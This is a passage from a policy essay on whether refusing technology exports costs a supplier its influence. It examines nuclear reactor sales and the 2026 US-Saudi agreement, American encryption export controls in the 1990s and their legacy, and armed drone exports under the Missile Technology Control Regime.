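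This finding supports both sides. If reactor exports are fairly safe, then refusing to sell reactors prevents little harm, and the supplier gives up a relationship that lets it watch and pressure the buyer. But buying a rival's reactor exposes the buyer to much the same pressure. A buyer that depends on Russian fuel has as much to lose from a Russian cut-off as a buyer that depends on American fuel has from an American one, provided Russia is willing to threaten it.

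### Do Russia and China ask for less?

American companies and officials who want easier export terms are partly right that Russian and Chinese reactors come with weaker rules. Menton, who works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, agrees in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (2026) that other suppliers have historically not asked for the same assurances as the United States. American agreements include an unusual right to approve or refuse the enrichment and reprocessing of anything supplied, or made with what was supplied. China has built reactors in Pakistan, which never joined the NPT and does not accept safeguards on all its facilities. China argued that its older commitments to Pakistan exempted those sales from the suppliers' 1992 rule. Few other governments were persuaded, but nobody stopped the sales.

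The United States has not been consistent either. In 2008 it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the same rule, although India had also stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its 1974 nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

The suppliers' policies may not differ on the most dangerous technology. Menton notes that neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in selling enrichment plants to its reactor customers. Russia has a commercial reason as well as a security one, because Rosatom likes to sell fuel for the life of a reactor and a customer with its own enrichment plant might not need it. Both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so both are supposed to require the Additional Protocol before they supply enrichment or reprocessing technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also obliges them to insist on IAEA safeguards for nuclear exports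 to countries without nuclear weapons. A Russian or Chinese reactor in a country that has signed the treaty is therefore subject to IAEA inspections. The United States also requires rights of consent and, until recently, required the Additional Protocol.

Safety is harder to judge, and it depends less on the seller because the buyer's own regulator has to license the plant. British regulators spent years examining a Chinese reactor design and approved it in 2022, so a Chinese company will meet strict safety requirements when a customer insists on them. A country building its first reactor may have an inexperienced regulator and rely on whatever the supplier recommends. A careless exporter could do the most damage in such a country, and an American supplier would also add the most to safety there.

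Some American rules apply even to reactors sold by other countries. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates signed an agreement with Washington in which it gave up enrichment and reprocessing. It then bought four South Korean reactors. The Korean design is based on an American one and uses American components, so the sale needed American approval and the Emirates needed the agreement, even though the United States had lost the order.

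### Saudi Arabia

People in Washington call the Emirati terms the "gold standard". Of the 26 nuclear cooperation agreements the United States has in force, only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet it, so a new agreement that falls short would not be unusual. By contrast, American governments have required their partners to have an Additional Protocol since George W. Bush's presidency, and Menton finds only two partners without one, Argentina and Brazil, which share a regional inspection system.

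Saudi Arabia refused both demands for more than a decade. It has said it could turn to China or Russia instead, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. Its crown prince has also said the kingdom would build a nuclear weapon if Iran did. In July 2026 the Trump administration signed an agreement that drops both demands.

Instead of adopting the Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia accepts extra inspections at sites where it cooperates with the United States. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, has read the texts and objects that the IAEA apparently couldn't demand access to undeclared sites elsewhere, which the Protocol was designed to allow. Under the agreement, the two governments may also agree to enrich uranium on Saudi soil, up to 5 percent after a two-year joint study and up to 20 percent after another study. Enriching uranium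 to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. If the first study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia would reportedly be free after ten years to pursue it alone or with another supplier.

The sales motive is explicit. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers" for its reactors and fuel, a list meant to favour American companies, and a confidential letter reportedly contains some form of exclusivity. The U.S. Energy Department's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) announced a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership". In an earlier report to Congress, which the Arms Control Association quotes, the administration promised "expanded influence in foreign countries hosting our reactors". That is the case against withholding, adopted as policy. (The main beneficiary would be Westinghouse, which now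 has Canadian owners.)

The argument has some force. Russia and China dominate the market, and Saudi Arabia has asked state companies from both countries, as well as from France and South Korea, to bid for its first two power reactors. If one of them won without an American agreement, the United States would have no right of consent over the fuel, and there would be no extra inspections. Even a limited inspection deal would give the IAEA more access than a stronger one that Saudi Arabia wouldn't sign. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said there is no near-term reason to enrich uranium in a country without a reactor, so the study may simply postpone the question.

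But Saudi Arabia's threat to buy elsewhere looks weaker on enrichment than on reactors. Washington held out for more than ten years, and in that time neither Russia nor China supplied enrichment technology, although both already had nuclear cooperation with the kingdom. In the earlier worked example, a supplier needs only to match the buyer's best alternative, and Saudi Arabia's was probably a reactor without an enrichment plant. The United States appears to have offered more than its rivals did. It may have had other reasons, including its wider relations with the kingdom and the wars over Iran's programme. But if it aimed to stop a rival from setting looser terms, it gave way on enrichment before any rival had undercut it.

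Looser export terms do not reliably bring orders either. Supporters of the 2008 nuclear agreement with India predicted reactor sales, but no American company has sold India a reactor since.

Relaxing a condition for one buyer also affects those who have already accepted it. The Emirati agreement allows revision if the United States gives a neighbour better terms, and Washington has opened the way to enrichment and reprocessing for South Korea. Squassoni (2026), in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn’t dead*, warns that the Saudi agreement could overturn 50 years of non-proliferation policy. That may overstate the effect, because much depends on the joint study's conclusions. The risk to the suppliers' 2011 rule is more immediate. Russia and China have so far had little reason to break it, but they will have a precedent if American enrichment technology goes to a country without the Additional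 Protocol.

As of early December 2026, the agreement has not taken effect. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects it to come into force later in the month. The Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, could still make it hard to carry out. President Trump has also demanded that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, and Saudi officials have avoided arguing about the demand.

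## American limits on encryption exports in the 1990s

The United States tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners for most of the 1990s. It probably slowed the spread of encryption by a few years, and it ended the decade with more influence over the world's ciphers than any other government. These results are surprising because encryption is much harder to withhold than nuclear technology. Enriching uranium requires a plant, while anyone can copy encryption software onto a disk, and the mathematics behind it is public. If reactor customers could find new suppliers within a decade, buyers of encryption ought to have found them almost at once.

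### Why 40 bits was too short

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If a cipher has no hidden weakness, an attacker has to try the keys one by one, like a burglar trying every combination on a safe. On average the right key turns up halfway through:

average search time = 2ⁿ⁻¹ / keys tested per second

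In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) estimated how long it would take to find an encryption key by trial and error. A programmable chip on a $400 card could test 30 million keys a second. At that rate, it would find a 40-bit key in about five hours on average, after trying half the possibilities (about 550 billion keys), at a cost of eight cents. Each extra bit doubles the work. The same card would need about 38 years to find a 56-bit key, the length used in the American government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), but a company that spent $300,000 on custom chips could find one in three hours. Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 for data that had to stay secret for 20 years.

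The Business Software Alliance, whose members wanted looser export rules, paid for this work, according to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996). But the arithmetic is easy to check, and by then people had broken 40-bit keys in practice. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, took eight days to find one, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

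Encrypting a message with a strong 128-bit key also takes little more computing than with a weak 40-bit one. Companies that sold products with short keys did so mainly because of the law.

### From munition to bargain

American regulations classed encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a State Department licence, as they would for weapons. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to loosen export rules for mass-market programs that used one of two named ciphers with 40-bit keys. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), by a National Research Council expert committee advising the government, found no technical basis for choosing 40 bits and attributed the choice to political compromise.

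The agreement also set a 512-bit cap on a different kind of key, which two computers with no prior contact use to establish a shared secret before communicating. The mathematics behind these keys allows shortcuts for breaking them, so they must be at least ten times as long as ordinary keys to be as safe. A 512-bit key is therefore weaker than its length suggests. Few people outside the industry noticed this cap at the time.

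According to the National Research Council, the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, which would make foreign messages harder for American intelligence to read. They were also intended to let officials see and influence what companies were building, because anyone who wanted to export had to ask for permission. The government was therefore using export licences as leverage over a technical specification.

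In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), President Clinton set the terms for moving non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's control list. Officials there normally have to consider whether buyers can get an equivalent product from another country. Clinton exempted encryption from that requirement because exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. He had evidently heard the argument that foreign rivals would sell encryption anyway, and the exemption kept exporters from relying on it.

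The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set out a bargain that accompanied the move. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they committed to developing or selling "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's knowledge. Companies had to submit a business plan, and the bureau would renew its permission every six months only if they met the plan's milestones. This conditional supply was unusual because the conditions applied to the American seller, while the foreign buyer had agreed to nothing and could still buy from other suppliers.

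Key recovery never became the norm. Customers had little reason to want it, and the permission to export 56-bit encryption that companies got in return soon lost its value. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, broke a message encrypted with 56-bit DES in 56 hours, using a machine that cost less than $250,000. Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length* records a second break in January 1999 that took about 22 hours.

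The US government also tried to get other supplier countries to restrict their exports. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But each government applied the agreement through its own laws, and some applied it loosely. Israel and Estonia, which both had companies selling strong encryption, were not members.

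On 14 January 2000 the United States lifted most of its limits, allowing companies to export encryption of any key length to most private customers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining requirements: a review before sale, reports afterwards, and licences to export strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

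### What the surveys counted

Throughout the decade, people fiercely disputed whether foreign rivals had filled the gap left by the export limits. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began listing encryption products in 1993, and by December 1997 it had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) at George Washington University updated the list in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They posted a call for information on mailing lists and newsgroups, went through trade publications and searched the web. In three weeks they added 149 products, for a total of 805 from 35 countries. Britain had the most, followed by Germany and Canada.

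Such counts are weaker evidence that withholding was pointless than critics of the controls claimed. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobbying group, helped pay for the 1999 survey, and some of the people who wrote it worked for a company that sold security software. More importantly, Hoffman and colleagues counted products, not customers, so a program with ten users counted as much as one with ten million. Only 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, definitely used ciphers stronger than DES.

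Quality was uneven as well. The National Research Council's committee had looked at brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products on the earlier list and found a British one that accepted a key of a single character. (It did not think American stand-alone products were any better on average. Hoffman and colleagues also judged foreign and American quality comparable.)

The committee distinguished programs that only encrypt from ordinary software, such as browsers and office programs, with encryption built in. Foreign vendors made many encryption-only programs but almost none of the ordinary software with built-in encryption, which is what most people would use. American companies accounted for more than half of the world's sales of information technology. In 1996 the committee therefore concluded that foreign vendors had "yet to fill the void" and that the controls had slowed the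 use of encryption abroad, though it could not say by how much. Some of the delay was due to lack of interest, since few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally buy it at any strength.

The committee also could not measure the cost to American companies. Estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. A "lost sale" is hard to define when the customer may have rejected the American bid over its price, or never asked for one.

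Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is the clearest case of a rival that grew because of the controls. American browsers sold abroad were limited to 40-bit keys, and Brokat sold banks software that raised the protection to 128 bits. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote, and had moved on to other kinds of electronic commerce. Encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue by then. As in the earlier numerical example, sales created by the American limits had funded the rival's improvement. But the lock-in was weak. Brokat became insolvent in 2001, mostly because of the dot-com crash, and no German standard for online banking security was adopted worldwide.

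The controls also damaged trust in American encryption. Cybernetica, an Estonian company, advertised encryption with "no backdoors", and a British company called exported American tools "crippled". In January 1999 an Indian defence research agency warned that American encryption was too weak to rely on, and Indian officials considered making banks buy Indian software. Buyers had some reason to be suspicious, since the American government was openly promoting products whose encrypted data it could read.

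Of the 167 strong foreign products in the 1999 figures, at least 123 used Triple DES, which applies the American DES cipher three times. At least 54 used IDEA, a Swiss cipher, and 36 used Blowfish, by the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier (many products offered several). Neither side made much of the fact that foreign companies had taken American customers with products built to American specifications. The companies used those specifications because their products had to work with everyone else's, and because researchers had spent two decades trying to break DES and had found little wrong with it except the short key.

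The United States therefore kept much of its influence over the technical specification but lost control over the limits on use. Rival products were safer for the customer, and their "weaker rules" meant longer keys and no access for the American government. This differs from the usual argument against withholding, in which the rival's product is less safe.

### Export-grade encryption on the web

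The limits did shape one international standard, by weakening it. Netscape, an American company, designed SSL, the protocol that protected "https" web pages, and an international body of engineers, the Internet Engineering Task Force, later developed it into TLS. Early versions of both protocols included "export-grade" options with 40-bit ciphers and 512-bit keys so that browsers and servers in different countries could connect without violating American law.

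The export limits also left many Americans with weak encryption. Because foreigners could download Netscape's free browser, the company kept that version's encryption at exportable strength and sold a stronger version in boxes to American customers. The National Research Council found that far more Americans used the free version. Other companies shipped a single weak version everywhere to avoid the expense of supporting two.

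After January 2000 the export-grade options had no purpose, but engineers left them in so that old software would keep working. As late as 2005, developers added a 512-bit number for use with these options to Apache, a popular web server program. Modern browsers no longer offered the weak options, and most people assumed the options were harmless.

In 2015 two groups of researchers showed that attackers could still exploit export-grade encryption. When a browser connects to a site, the two first agree on which encryption to use. An attacker between them could interfere with that negotiation to make them use export-grade keys, then break the keys and read the traffic. The first attack, FREAK, relied on bugs in browsers, while the second, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol.

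Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet to count the servers that still accepted the export-grade keys that FREAK needed. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues did the same for Logjam in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*.

| Finding | Servers measured | Share accepting export-grade keys |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK, 3 March 2015 | Secure servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% |
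| FREAK, 3 March 2015 | All secure web servers | 26.3% |
| FREAK, 3 March 2015 | Secure servers at the million most popular domains | 9.6% |
| Logjam, March 2015 scan | Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 8.4% |

These figures count servers that an attacker could have targeted and don't measure how many were actually attacked. Within about a week of the FREAK announcement, administrators had cut the vulnerable share of servers with trusted certificates from 36.7 to 6.5 percent. The National Security Agency (NSA), which had helped to run the old export controls, was among those exposed. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers broke the key of the agency's public website for about $100 and could insert content into the site, though this gave them no access to the agency's internal network.

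Critics of withholding rarely consider this kind of lock-in. The American limit outlived the law by 15 years because American companies had supplied so much software with the weak encryption that was legal to export. If the government had banned encryption exports outright, foreigners would probably have built the web's security without a 512-bit option.

The engineers did not always adapt their standards to American export law. For IPsec, a protocol that protects traffic between whole networks, the same task force required Triple DES and made single DES optional. Companies from many countries built products to that specification while the United States still restricted the export of Triple DES.

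### A Belgian cipher for the American government

By the mid-1990s DES needed a replacement. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that sets technical standards for federal computers, invited anyone in the world to propose one. It asked for keys of at least 128 bits and required the winner to be free for everyone to use. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which had just taken over licensing encryption exports. The same department was therefore asking foreigners to help design a cipher too strong for American companies to export freely.

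Ten of the 15 candidates for the new American encryption standard came from abroad. Cryptographers spent the next two years publicly trying to break the candidates, often those of their rivals, and NIST held three open conferences, one of them in Rome. Schneier, who had his own candidate, wrote in 1999 that the winner could well be foreign. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published its reasons. The cipher became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. The NSA later approved it for secret documents, and it now protects most of the world's web traffic, phones and disks.

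Foreign governments did not have to adopt AES, and no American company could threaten to withhold it. NIST gained influence by running a contest that outsiders trusted, partly because they could win it. This fits Büthe and Mattli's finding that influence in standards bodies depends more on good organisation than on economic power. The United States also chose the cipher the world came to use just after a decade of refusing to export strong ones. That is hard to reconcile with the first step in the argument against withholding, that influence over rules comes from supplying the technology.

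However, the AES contest doesn't show that sales were irrelevant. American agencies had to buy products with approved ciphers, which gave every security company a reason to support AES. American software also dominated the market, and after January 2000 companies could export it with AES included. If the 40-bit limit had survived, European companies could have sold products using AES more freely than American companies could. Export controls can obstruct standards work as well as sales, which is why the US government later exempted some of that work from its controls on Chinese companies.

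An open contest also limits what its organiser can ask for. NIST could decide which cipher won, but if it had insisted on key recovery, foreigners would have abandoned the contest. When the NSA apparently tried to get such access secretly, the Americans lost much of the trust they had earned. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had standardised in 2006, and NIST withdrew the generator. Freedom to Tinker (2015), a technology policy blog, noted that the NSA was recommending a newer method that avoided one of the weaknesses behind Logjam, but that security specialists hesitated to take its advice. The NSA lost influence over a technical standard because specialists distrusted it, not because the United States had refused to sell anything.

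### Post-quantum encryption

A large enough quantum computer could break the methods now used to agree on keys and sign data, though AES is much less exposed. In 2016 NIST began another open contest, for replacements that would resist such a machine, and received 82 proposals from 25 countries. It published the first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM, the main one for agreeing on keys, came from a team of researchers based largely in Europe.

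NIST's lead is still large in 2026. The makers of the main browsers added ML-KEM soon after it appeared, and Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that post-quantum methods already protected most connections from human users. Britain recommends the NIST standards. Other governments follow them less closely. Germany recommends two methods that NIST did not choose in 2024 along with the NIST standards, and South Korea ran its own contest and picked four Korean designs in January 2025.

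China is developing separate cryptographic standards. It already requires its own ciphers in many government and critical systems. The International Organization for Standardization has accepted several of them, but they are little used outside China. Chinese researchers entered NIST's post-quantum contest, and one of their designs reached the second round. But in February 2025 a Chinese standards institute opened its own programme, inviting proposals worldwide for new public-key methods, block ciphers and hash functions, which cover most of what NIST standardises.

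One likely reason China is choosing its own encryption standards is that Beijing doesn't want its secrets to depend on an American agency's choices, especially after 2013. Withholding can't be the direct cause, because anyone in China can download and use NIST's standards for free, but American controls on other technologies may have strengthened Beijing's wish for self-reliance. The Chinese institute has nevertheless copied NIST's method, including its call for foreign entries. If its choices differ from NIST's, companies that sell in both markets will probably have to support two sets of ciphers.

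## Armed drones the United States would not sell

Armed drones fit the warning about rivals better than reactor fuel or encryption does. For most of the 2010s the United States refused to sell them to all but a few allies. China and then Turkey sold them instead, and both seem to have asked less of their buyers than Washington would have. It is much less clear that the United States lost influence over how other countries use drones by refusing to sell them, or that selling them would have given it any.

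### A missile rule applied to aircraft

The refusals go back to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven countries founded in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction. It now has 35 members and, like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, is a supplier cartel without a treaty. Members agree on guidelines by consensus, and each applies them through its own export licences. The strictest guideline covers "Category I" systems, which can carry 500 kilograms or more for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to these and export them only on rare occasions.

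In the 1980s most drones were practice targets or short-range spotters, and many flew only one way. Horowitz (2017), a political scientist who has worked at the Pentagon, explains that the founders therefore treated drones as a kind of cruise missile but exempted crewed aircraft, although many exceed both limits. By the 2010s a large drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper could circle for hours, fire guided missiles and fly home, but it was still in Category I. The United States could more easily sell a NATO ally an F-35, its newest fighter, than an unarmed Reaper.

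The 500-kilogram payload limit has little military meaning, and suppliers can easily design around it because nobody verifies the payloads they announce. China is not a member of the regime but has said since 1991 that it follows the guidelines, and the armed drones it exports tend to have announced payloads just below the limit. Israel, also outside the regime, agreed to sell India a version of its Heron TP drone rated for a 450-kilogram payload, while its own forces fly a version that exceeds the limit.

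The MTCR sets technical limits on what suppliers may sell, and a government can respect them while selling small armed drones to anyone. American rules on how buyers could use drones came from a separate export policy of February 2015. Buyers had to promise to follow international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. If they broke the promise, the United States could stop supplying spare parts and ammunition.

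### China's customers

The best evidence on who filled the gap comes from a dataset covering 1994 to 2019. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020; reprinted in Al Majalla) reports the main counts. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of the 18 bought from China. Nine of those 11 were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. In those years, the United States exported armed drones only to France. Overall, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them.

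*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) uses yearly data on countries to identify what predicts whether they pursue or obtain armed drones. Security threats such as terrorism and a government's desire for status both mattered. Whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference from 1994 to 2010, but it did from 2011. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change to China's arrival as an exporter, which made drones easier to get, particularly for non-democracies.

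The timing supports them, because if autocrats had simply wanted drones more than elected leaders did, the difference should have appeared earlier. However, only three countries had armed drones before 2011, so there were few acquisitions in which it could have appeared. The ratio of eight is also less solid than it sounds. At least three of the 18 new owners were democracies (France and two of China's customers), and a few more purchases by democracies would have reduced the ratio considerably.

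The design can't show that American refusals brought China into the market. China was modernising its own forces and had an arms industry looking for customers, so it might well have exported drones whatever Washington did. The dataset also can't identify which buyers would have chosen American drones if they could. The evidence is fairly good for Jordan. Lin-Greenberg (2016) reported in *New Declaration on UAV Exports Unlikely to Reduce Drone Proliferation* that Jordan looked to China after losing patience with American refusals. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had also asked for large American drones and been turned down. But China also sold armed drones to Myanmar and Turkmenistan. It is hard to imagine any recent American government arming either country, so the American reading of the MTCR made no difference to those two sales.

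China sold its drones on looser terms, with relatively few restrictions on how buyers used them, according to Horowitz and colleagues. They quote Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, who said one selling point was that China makes no demands about other governments' internal policies.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, drew the conclusion that critics of withholding draw. In CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017), the argument is that a partner who buys elsewhere is a partner whose conduct the United States can no longer shape. With a sale, American officers could have trained the buyer's crews to avoid civilian casualties, and the buyer would have signed the 2015 promises. CNAS recommended "targeted, conditional exports" to close partners. This is a sensible argument, but it describes an opportunity. It offers no case of a buyer that became more careful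 because its drones were American. (Horowitz helped to write this report too, so it isn't independent support for his academic work.)

### Turkey overtakes China

China's lead was short. According to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), Chinese drone sales peaked in 2014, and Turkey was the largest supplier by 2021. Between 2018 and September 2023, China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent.

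China's early sales of armed drones did not stop its customers from buying elsewhere. Pakistan had bought Chinese armed drones for about a decade when it turned to Turkey in 2021. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates seem to regard Turkish drones partly as an upgrade on their Chinese ones, according to Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024). Drone sales do create some lock-in, because only Turkish companies make the small guided rockets that fit certain Turkish models, and customers need Turkey for software updates and to maintain the optics. But the best-selling model, the Bayraktar TB2, costs about $5 million, so a government that dislikes its supplier can afford to start a second fleet, which is far harder with fighter jets.

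Turkey, which largely filled the gap, is itself a member of the MTCR. Its TB2 drone is too small to fall under the limits that applied to the Reaper, so Turkey could sell it widely without breaking any guideline. The members had agreed to hold back large drones, but most of the demand turned out to be for smaller ones.

American refusals to sell arms did help create this competitor, though they covered weapons in general and began long before drones were armed. The United States and European countries restricted arms sales to Turkey after it invaded northern Cyprus in 1974. Turkey later flew American and then Israeli surveillance drones against Kurdish insurgents. Baykar, which makes the TB2, began developing its own drones in 2000, and the Turkish government opened large contracts to private firms in 2004. Crisis Group thinks each new round of sanctions spurred Turkish production. In 2020,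 for instance, Canada banned the use of its cameras and targeting sensors on the TB2 because Azerbaijan was using the drones in its war with Armenia, and a Turkish company has since helped supply the optics.

Price probably mattered more than the American refusals in winning Turkey its customers. A Reaper costs an estimated $20 million, four times as much as a TB2. The TB2 may be the better purchase for a government that mainly wants to hit insurgents from the air, so Washington could have offered such a buyer Reapers without conditions and still had no leverage.

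Experts and officials disagree about whether Turkey's rules are weaker. Some Western experts told Crisis Group that Turkey has a "no-questions-asked policy". Turkish officials reply that the defence and foreign ministries review every sale and that the contracts forbid buyers to target civilians. A former head of the state procurement agency has also spoken of a "kill switch" in exported drones. If it works as described, it would give Turkey firmer control than a written promise gives the United States. But Turkey has sold to Mali and Burkina Faso, which Western governments have mostly been reluctant to arm, and cases in which Turkey publicly punished a buyer for misuse are hard to find.

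The United States had never sold armed drones to Ethiopia, but it seems to have influenced their supply by putting pressure on Turkey, an ally that had. In 2022 journalists reported that Ethiopian forces had used Turkish drones against civilians in the war in Tigray, which both governments denied. The United States criticised the sales, and Turkey briefly suspended them, though the evidence for the suspension is one Turkish official's account.

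### The declaration of October 2016

The United States also tried to write rules for armed drones directly. On 5 October 2016 the State Department published a one-page declaration that 44 other governments had joined. In this *Joint Declaration* (2016), they recognised five principles:

- International law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law, applies to armed drones as it does to other weapons.
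- Governments should export armed drones responsibly, in line with existing norms on arms control.
- Exports should be consistent with existing control regimes and take into account how well the buyer has kept its international obligations.
- Voluntary openness about exports is important, with due regard to national security.
- The signatories will keep discussing how states can transfer and use these drones responsibly.

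They added that nothing in the principles should undermine a state's legitimate interest in making, exporting or buying drones. A few days before publication, Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, had attacked the draft in Defense News' *New draft on drone export rules more problematic than original* (2016). She called it a "hollow shell" and pointed out that it set weaker standards than the United States already required of its own customers.

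Support grew to 48 countries by the end of the month and 53 by the following year, according to *Increasing Transparency, Oversight and Accountability of Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2017), a study by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. These signatures weaken the case that influence over rules comes from supplying the technology. By Horowitz's count in mid-2017, the United States had exported armed drones only to Britain and had approved arming some that Italy already owned. Dozens of governments that had never received an American armed drone signed anyway, including Nigeria, whose armed drones were Chinese. But signing required almost nothing of governments, and many signatories were American allies with other reasons to sign.

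The countries that did not sign matter more than the signatories. China, Russia, Israel and France did not sign, and Turkey was not on the first list either. *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (Jensen 2016) also notes that the Emirates, an important buyer, was absent. Lin-Greenberg objected that customers who couldn't meet the principles would go to China or Israel instead.

These absences are hard to attribute to American export policy. China and Israel were competitors, so Washington had no drone sale to offer or refuse them. In the spring of 2017, Defense News' *Uncertainty at State Department holding up new agreement on armed drones* reported that Israeli manufacturers suspected the text was designed to hurt their industry. The United States would have looked more self-interested to them if it had held a larger share of the market. France, which did buy American drones, also stayed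 out.

American conduct was another obstacle. *Approaches to Technology and Policy* (2018), a briefing by the British disarmament group Article 36, questioned whether the state whose drone strikes had caused the most harm and controversy should be the one to define responsible use. CNAS, which wanted more exports, partly agreed. The American government had acknowledged 473 strikes outside active war zones between 2009 and 2015 and put the civilian deaths at 64 to 116, while independent groups estimated 200 to 900. CNAS thought the secrecy around these strikes made them look illegitimate and set a dangerous precedent, problems that no change in export licensing would have fixed.

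The declaration was meant to lead to detailed standards, with talks starting in early 2017. The signatories postponed the meeting until June to give the new Trump administration time to decide what it wanted. In late March, 113 senior State Department posts still had no nominee. Just Security, a law and policy site, reported that by September a small group of states led by the United States was drafting more detailed standards. These would be politically but not legally binding, according to Rights and Security International's *Joint civil society statement on US-led drone export initiative*. In a statement that Amnesty International published that month, campaign groups asked for firm commitments instead of principles, and for a process to review whether states kept them.

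Nothing public seems to have come of the draft. In October 2018 Article 36 was still discussing the one-page text of 2016. The United States had persuaded more than 50 governments to start discussing limits on use, then mostly failed to continue the discussion. American diplomats told Defense News that the other signatories were waiting for Washington to lead, so the United States had an opportunity to shape the standards even though it had sold hardly any armed drones.

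### Freer sales since 2020

On 24 July 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would treat selected Category I drones as if they were in the less restricted Category II, provided they flew slower than 800 kilometres an hour, a condition the Reaper met. The White House said the old standards gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the regime and left allies with inferior equipment. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reported objections to the change, including Stohl's prediction that it would not win back markets because demand was shifting to smaller drones that the strictest limits had never covered.

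She appears to have been right, at least at first. CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones after the change. The administration soon approved sales to Taiwan and the Emirates. In December 2021, however, the Emirates suspended talks on the F-35 fighters in the same package, partly because of American restrictions on operating them. Crisis Group later reported an Emirati plan to buy 120 TB2s. If the MTCR had been the main obstacle, relaxing it should have led to more exports. Price, slow approvals and the conditions attached to sales were still obstacles.

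In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, which is close to what Horowitz proposed in 2017. An unnamed American official said the aim was to take the lead in the market instead of leaving it to Turkey and China (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s.

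As of late 2026, there is little sign that freer sales have restored U.S. influence over how buyers use drones. It may be too early to tell, since large drones take years to deliver. The government also may not have been seeking that influence, since its official reasons for freer sales were mostly about competitiveness, markets and speed.

Selling more drones may, however, reduce American influence over the MTCR guidelines. Horowitz had wanted the members to agree on an exemption for drones together, to protect the rules on missiles, but the United States reinterpreted the guidelines alone both times. Critics in 2020 feared that other members would do the same for their own exports. If one does, the United States will be badly placed to object.

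### Does arming a country make it comply?

The drone trade is too new and too secretive for a good study of whether buyers follow the seller's rules. The nearest evidence concerns American military aid. In *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011) tested three accounts of what such aid does. The labels used here are from Sullivan's summary for policymakers, *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?* In the "arms for influence" account, more aid brings more cooperation. In the "lonely superpower" account, governments that depend on American weapons defy Washington to avoid looking like puppets. In the "reverse leverage" account, large amounts of aid are a sign that the United States needs the recipient, for example for its bases or intelligence, and the recipient knows it.

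Sullivan and colleagues covered the years 1990 to 2004 and measured cooperation from records of what governments did to and with each other. Aid and cooperation affect each other, which makes the effect of aid hard to isolate. If the United States gives most to the governments that are hardest to win over, aid will be correlated with defiance even if it increases cooperation. To address this, they used one set of models that estimated the effects in both directions at the same time. Another allowed for the fact that the United States chooses whom to aid. They also controlled for how similar the two governments' preferences already were.

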